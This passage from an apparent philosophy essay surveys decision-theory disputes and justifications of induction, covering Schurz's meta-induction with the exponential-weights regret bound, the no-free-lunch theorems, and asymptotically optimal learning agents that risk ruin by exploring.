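MacAskill also finds it implausible that functional decision theory's advice changes abruptly with the source of a correlation. If a gene makes people likely to take one box and also determines what the box contains, the theory recommends taking both. If a predictor fills the box by running the chooser's own procedure, the theory recommends taking one. Defenders reply that this difference should matter. But that makes a predictor who uses a brain scan a hard case. If the scan only detects a property that most one-boxers have, the payoff depends on that property and not on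 the act, so the problem may not be fair. The usual version of the problem doesn't specify how the predictor works.

### Scores and reasons

The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld concludes from disputes like these that there is no agreed way to measure which of two decision theories does better, even on a single problem. He suspects that choosing a measure is about as hard as choosing a theory, because each plausible measure corresponds fairly directly to a plausible theory. In Newcomb's problem, for example, causal decision theory wins if we hold the contents of the box fixed, and evidential decision theory wins if we average over everyone with the same information. In the version with transparent boxes, functional decision theory wins if we also average over what people might have seen in them. Letting programs compete in a simulated world wouldn't avoid this difficulty, because the designer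 would have to decide how many predictors to include.

Some writers on decision theory think people shouldn't start from verdicts such as "take one box". In their view, a verdict is only a claim that the reasons for an act are decisive, so it can't be a further reason, however obvious it feels. They compare someone who starts from a verdict to a gambler who feels sure he should play a dice game and then picks probabilities that make playing profitable. Strong feelings about a case can still help people find reasons. For example, someone who feels she should cooperate with an exact copy of herself might ask why. Perhaps it matters what her act is evidence of, or perhaps she somehow controls what the copy does. She should then judge each idea on its merits.

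A strong feeling might reflect good reasons that nobody has yet put into words. But such feelings should be trusted only if they have a good track record, and nobody has compiled a track record for puzzles about predictors.

This approach usefully stops people from adjusting a theory until it gives the answers they already wanted, but it isn't neutral between decision theories. For example, its defenders say that an act is better if it would certainly cause better consequences, and that this reason needs no further support. Taking both boxes certainly causes the agent to have $1,000 more, so an evidential decision theorist would reject this reason or limit it to cases without predictors. The approach also casts doubt on exploitability arguments, because losing money over a series of choices doesn't show what was wrong with any one of them.

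### What all sides can accept

Almost everyone accepts that an agent should not choose an option if some alternative does better in every state, as long as the agent's choices neither affect the state of the world nor provide evidence about it. This principle excludes the rules of minimizing expected utility and aiming for a utility of 3. It also excludes the rule that permits everything, if a good rule has to forbid such options and not just allow better ones.

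The standard excludes more rules if we extend it to series of choices that catch the agent by surprise. Maximin and the square-root rule fail if their followers apply them to one offer at a time, and so do circular preferences. This gives the patient who had to choose between expected utility theory and the square-root rule a reason to prefer expected utility theory. The reason is weaker, though, because someone who knows what offers are coming can follow the square-root rule and still avoid the loss.

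The extended standard gives no clear result where predictors are involved, because each side can point to a case in which the other loses money needlessly. In Wells's example, the evidential decision theorist pays $2,000 and then takes the box for free, so she ends up $2,000 worse off than if she had looked at the light and done the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a single choice in which a causal decision theorist voluntarily loses money in expectation, and extend it to a Dutch book over time.

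Avoiding sure losses also doesn't correct bad credences. The buyer with credence 0.9 loses 0.315 on average if the event has a probability of 0.1, but she would gain if it happened every time. The woman who bets on black can use the repaired version of counterinduction and never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. An agent with a dogmatic prior isn't certain to do better by leaving, because its prior allows for the possibility of hell. To count such credences as bad, we have to compare results in the actual world. With predictions, everyone can see those results whatever they predicted, and regret bounds use this fact.

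## Guarantees proved without relying on the rule

Regret measures how much worse a method has done than the best method in a given pool, over the same sequence of cases. Even people who distrust a rule have to accept a proof that its regret stays small on every possible sequence, because the proof doesn't use the rule. Hans Reichenbach attempted an early defence of this kind for induction in the 1930s.

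### Reichenbach's argument

Reichenbach accepted Hume's conclusion that nobody can prove induction will succeed. He compared people who rely on induction to a patient whose doctor doesn't know whether an operation will save him, but knows that nothing else could. The patient has a good reason to have the operation even though it may fail.

Reichenbach defended the straight rule, the standard rule of using the observed frequency as one's estimate of the long-run frequency. Its estimates converge on the long-run frequency if there is one, so if any method finds that frequency, the straight rule does too.

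Salmon objected in 1957 that infinitely many other rules have the same property. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through one of them. After n tosses, its estimate is a weighted average that gives weight 1/n to the counterinductive estimate (one minus the observed frequency) and the remaining weight to the observed frequency. If the first toss lands heads, the straight rule's estimate is 1 and this rule's is 0. After two heads in three tosses, the estimates are 2/3 and 5/9. They never differ by more than 1/n, so they reach the same limit. Reichenbach preferred the straight rule because it is easier to handle, but he didn't think this made its estimates more likely to be true. His argument therefore gives no reason to trust the straight rule's estimate today over any other number.

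The other half of the argument has a flaw too. Suppose a coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. The share of heads swings between about a third and two-thirds forever, so it has no limit, but anyone who spots the pattern can predict every toss. A clairvoyant could predict every toss even without a pattern. Reichenbach replied that an inductive reasoner would notice the clairvoyant's success and expect it to continue. Sterkenburg points out in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that Reichenbach never made this idea precise, and that doing so seems impossible if one rule has to handle both the tosses and the people predicting them.

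### Combining methods by their past success

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has developed the idea since 2004 by separating two kinds of induction. Object-induction predicts events from past events. Meta-induction combines the predictions of all available methods, giving more weight to those that have done better so far. Schurz took the mathematics from prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning.

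In each round, every method in the pool predicts a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the next ball is red. The meta-inductivist sees these predictions and makes her own. Then everyone sees the ball, and each prediction receives a loss between 0 and 1. A simple loss is the distance between the prediction and the outcome, counting red as 1 and black as 0.

She can't simply copy the method with the best record. Suppose one method always predicts red, another always predicts black, and she picks red when they are tied. If the balls alternate, starting with black, she is wrong every time, while each method is wrong only half the time. Any strategy that has to name a colour faces the same danger, since each ball might be the colour it didn't name. She avoids this by hedging, or predicting a weighted average of the methods' predictions.

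The standard way to set the weights is the exponential-weights algorithm:

1. Give each of the K methods a weight of 1.
2. Predict the weighted average of their predictions.
3. After seeing the outcome, multiply each method's weight by e^(−η × its loss), where η is a positive number that controls how quickly the weights respond.
4. Go back to step 2.

After n rounds, a method with total loss L has weight e^(−ηL). If L* is the smallest total loss of any method in the pool, the algorithm's own total loss is at most

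L* + (ln K)/η + ηn/8.

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, W, which starts at K. After n rounds, W is at least e^(−ηL*), because the best method alone contributes that much. By Hoeffding's lemma, each round multiplies W by at most e^(−ηa + η²/8), where a is the weighted average of the methods' losses in that round. If the loss function is convex, the loss of an average prediction never exceeds the average of the losses, so the algorithm's loss in the round is at most a. After n rounds, W is therefore at most K × e^(−ηA + η²n/8), where A is the algorithm's total loss. Combining the two limits on W and taking logarithms gives the bound.

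Setting η to √(8 ln K / n) makes the bound as small as possible, and the average regret per round is then at most

√(ln K / 2n).

With 10 methods and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043, and the algorithm's total loss exceeds that of the best method by at most 107, or about 0.011 per round. With 1,000 methods, the per-round bound rises only to 0.019. *MetaCURL* (2024) uses a bound of the same form for learning in changing environments.

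This choice of η requires knowing the number of rounds in advance. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, uses a version in which η shrinks as the rounds go on. Its bound is looser, at 1.77 × √(ln K / n), or about 0.027 in the same example.

No step in the proof assumes that the future resembles the past. Suppose the woman who kept betting on black at the urn with 80% red balls lets the algorithm combine her predictions with those of the man who bets on red. Over 10,000 draws, its average loss will be at most 0.006 above that of whichever of them does better. Using it therefore raises her average loss by at most 0.006 if she is right about the urn, and lowers it by about 0.6 if he is. After 1,000 draws from the actual urn, the algorithm would give her predictions less than a millionth of the weight it gives his. She can still refuse to use it if she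 is certain that black will catch up, but she can't object that it assumes induction.

### Following the worst method

Suppose a rule copies whichever method has the largest total loss. Its pool contains one method that is always right and one that is always wrong, and it starts with the wrong one. The table compares the rule's total regret with that of exponential weights, whose η is set for 10,000 rounds.

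| Rounds | Exponential weights | Following the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 10,000 |

The second rule's regret grows by 1 in every round, the maximum possible, yet the rule endorses itself by its own standard. If its user has to choose among the two methods and the rule itself by picking whichever has the worst record, she may keep the rule because it is tied for worst. She would approve of it however long the table was, while the regret column shows how much she loses by following it.

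### A guarantee relative to the pool

If all ten methods are horoscopes, the algorithm will do almost as well as the best horoscope. Schurz accepts this and claims only that meta-induction is optimal among the available methods, because in some possible worlds no method predicts well.

A user can at least see from the losses so far that her pool is poor. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) defends a similarly modest guarantee for rules that choose among hypotheses from simple and complex classes. For the simpler classes, a hypothesis's error on the data is probably close to its true error, so if that error is high, the user has reason to start again. She learns roughly how accurate her predictions are, but has no guarantee that they will be accurate.

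With ten fixed methods and 10,000 cases, for example, there is at least a 95% chance that every method's observed error rate is within 0.018 of its true error rate. But this calculation assumes that past and future cases are independent random draws from the same source. Hume questioned this kind of assumption, and the regret bound doesn't depend on it.

Sterkenburg (2019) argues in a follow-up paper that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that still holds when new methods join the pool. Schurz says he has extended his results to growing pools. Eckhart Arnold objected in 2010 that no strategy can in general be optimal for an infinite pool. Schurz answers that people have finite minds and can only ever consider finitely many methods.

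### From meta-induction back to induction

The theorem supports meta-induction, but the original question was about ordinary induction. Schurz connects the two by observing that methods that predict events inductively have so far done better than those that don't. Meta-induction therefore favours them, and he concludes that we are justified in favouring them too. He thinks this escapes Hume's circle because mathematics, not induction, justifies the meta-inductive step.

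Sterkenburg thinks this argument gets closer to justifying induction than any before it, but he has two reservations. One is that science needs more than the best record. It must have done so much better than its rivals that it has nearly all the weight. If science has ten times the weight of each of 100 rivals, it still has only about 9% of the total, and the rivals will determine the prediction if they agree with each other.

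His other reservation is that the argument only justifies following science for now. If some other method began to predict much better, the algorithm would gradually switch to it. *On Explaining the Success of Induction* (2021) returns to this criticism.

Schurz replies that "for now" could mean two things. If it means "on present evidence", he agrees, but adds that the same is true of every scientific theory. This seems right, and a recommendation that could never change would be worse. If it means "only for the next prediction", he thinks meta-induction can do more. People can run prediction games about the distant future, or about past events that nobody used in designing the methods, such as ice ages about 100,000 years apart.

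He then looks for cases where the combined predictions are roughly exchangeable, meaning they depend on how often something has happened but not on when or in what order. He argues that if this holds across many varied games, and the pool includes both a simple inductive rule and methods that always predict the same outcome, people are justified in projecting the pattern generally. He concedes that laws meant to hold forever need further principles.

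Even so, a good average doesn't guarantee that the next prediction will be good. A total regret of 107 over 10,000 rounds is compatible with a loss of 1 in the next round. Someone who has to make one irreversible decision therefore needs more than a bound on an average.

The newest criticism, from Bakshi (2025) in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, is that meta-induction can't prefer induction to methods that have matched it perfectly until today but will depart from it later, because their records are identical. How much this matters depends on the pool of methods. Suppose it contains induction and nine such copies, all with equal weight. If only one copy departs from induction tomorrow, 90% of the weight still supports induction's prediction, but if all nine depart, only 10% does. The regret bound holds in both cases, and copies that turn out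 wrong will soon lose their weight, but the recommendations for tomorrow are very different.

Schurz would keep the copies out of the pool because they take longer programs to describe. Bakshi answers that giving complicated methods no weight means assuming they won't predict best, which is the kind of inductive assumption about the world that the argument was supposed to avoid. This objection seems correct about tomorrow's prediction, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which doesn't imply that the best method so far will stay the best.

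Bakshi also asks how to identify the inductive method whose record we are supposed to check. Schurz and Paul Thorn had suggested using Norton's theory, but it can conflict with meta-induction. Norton's theory supports Marie Curie's inference about radium chloride, but meta-induction couldn't have supported it at the time because that way of predicting had no outstanding record yet.

### No free lunch

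David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out any general advantage for meta-induction. If every possible sequence of 10,000 red and black balls gets equal weight, the next ball after any initial draws is red in half of the continuations and black in the other half. Every method that relies only on past draws is therefore right half the time on average, whether inductive, counterinductive or meta-inductive.

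This is consistent with the regret bound, which compares methods on each sequence separately. Suppose the pool contains "always red" and "always black". On a sequence with 80% red balls, the algorithm's average loss is at most 0.206. On sequences where the colours are nearly even, its average loss may be slightly above 0.5. The gains and losses cancel out when averaged over all sequences.

Giving every sequence equal weight isn't neutral either. In more than 99.99% of these sequences, between 48% and 52% of the balls are red, so an urn like the woman's gets almost no weight from the start. Someone who used these weights as credences would still give red an even chance on the last draw after seeing 8,000 red balls in the first 9,999. Schurz notes that this distribution, which Carnap had studied, makes learning from experience impossible.

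The no-free-lunch theorems refute the claim that induction must beat guessing on average over all possible sequences. Meta-inductivists don't need that claim, but they can't prove that any method in their pool will beat guessing in the actual world. They have to judge that from the method's record.

### When acts determine what an agent learns

An agent that sees only the results of its own actions can't measure how well the methods it didn't follow would have done, so a regret bound of this kind can't guarantee that it will overcome a dogmatic prior.

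Theorists have therefore looked for guarantees that hold regardless of the agent's prior. One is asymptotic optimality, which Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined in 2011. An agent meets the strong version if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position. The weak version only requires the shortfall, averaged over time, to approach zero.

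AIXI is neither weakly nor strongly asymptotically optimal, but agents that explore more can do better. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal. It explores whenever it expects to gain more information than a threshold that falls over time. In 2015, Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent, Inq, that achieves it if the agent plans only a limited distance ahead.

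The earlier agent that could stay for 0.1 a day or leave for good illustrates this exploration. Its credence that leaving yields nothing is 0.95. Leaving would settle the question, so the expected information from leaving is about 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit from a fair coin toss. The agent learns nothing by staying, so that figure never changes. Once BayesExp's threshold falls below it, the agent leaves, even though staying is still the better choice by its own credences.

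Exploration frees the agent from its dogma and multiplies its reward by ten if the fear was unfounded, but leaves it with a reward of 0 forever if the fear was correct. It counts as asymptotically optimal in both cases, because no policy could do better once the agent is trapped.

### Curiosity and ruin

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that the danger is general. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action keeps the agent close to the maximum reward for ever. Then, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either make the event happen or lose the ability to. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal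 agents.

The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every plan. Suppose it stopped trying some plan after n attempts. In another possible environment, everything looks exactly the same up to that point, but attempt n + 1 leads to heaven. The agent would have to do well there too, and it could only do so by trying once more. If one of the plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

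This agent can never stop exploring because it might be missing heaven, unlike a dogmatic agent, which never explores because it expects hell if it does. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

The theorem doesn't say how soon the outcome must occur, so an agent with a short life might avoid it. It also doesn't apply in the same way when every mistake is reversible, as much of the field assumes. But anyone who wants an agent to be safe in a world with permanent traps can't also require it to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

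Cohen and colleagues think an agent can reasonably stop exploring, and they illustrate this with a choice between two actions. The first always yields 0.5. The second yields 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent has credence 0.5 that the date never comes. With later rewards discounted by 10% per step, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from the first action. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, its credence that the reward will ever come falls to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying it, even without a dogmatic prior.

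A different guarantee applies to an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's choices, the more often it lets the mentor act. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but must be someone who won't cause the disaster people are worried about. If the mentor never leaves home, an agent that is afraid to go outside won't learn from the mentor what is there.

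### What the proofs take for granted

The regret bound requires a pool of methods whose predictions are available, and Mentee's guarantee requires a trustworthy mentor. Both also require a scale of loss or reward, which the mathematics can't supply. We can use a regret bound to show that a rule fails at its user's aim, but not that the aim is worth having. For example, someone who wants to be wrong about the balls can replace each loss with 1 minus that loss and run exponential weights on the new numbers. If loss is measured by distance and there are only two possible outcomes, the proof still works, and it guarantees that she will be almost as wrong as the most mistaken method in her pool.

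All these proofs also rely on deductive logic. Someone who affirms the consequent can "prove" that following the worst method has no regret, since that fallacy lets her prove anything. The bound gives her no independent reason to trust logic. But the woman at the urn accepted logic and arithmetic. She disputed only the claim that red would stay ahead, and she can check every step of the proof while still disputing it.
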